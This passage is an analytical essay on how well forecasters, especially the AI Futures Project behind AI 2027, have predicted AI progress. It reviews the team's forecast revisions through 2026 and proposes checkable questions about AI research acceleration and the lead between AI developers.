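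Recent forecasters have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress than overestimated it. Christiano says he underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi. Another forecaster titled a post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

The AI Futures Project has predicted some developments too early and others too late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the project's own review, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The team itself estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of the predicted amount. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that AI companies' revenue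 had since risen above the level in the scenario.

The team's forecasts have also moved back and forth:

- **December 2025:** its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, largely because the team expected less help from AI along the way (AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025)).
- **April 2026:** Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after coding agents had improved faster than the team expected (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)).
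- **August 2026:** the forecasts had become only slightly earlier, and the team felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).
- **November 2026:** all the authors of the new update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, and this team publishes its reasoning and grades its own forecasts, which few others do. But if METR is right, the December revision moved in the wrong direction on how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff. The team's estimate of this speedup has gone from a small fraction of what AI 2027 predicted to five months ahead of that prediction. Either the speedup grew extremely fast during 2026, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

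These track records cover predictions of what AI can do and when. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers or world domination, because neither has happened, and someone who forecasts test scores well may have no special skill at forecasting wars or coups.

Forecasters could at least build a record on the earlier steps. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot of a suitable kind of question. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at a range of AI research tasks by 2027. A companion question could ask how many months behind the leader the second-best developer would be a year later. People could check the answers within a few years and would learn much more from them about whether one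 actor is likely to win than from another predicted date for superintelligence.
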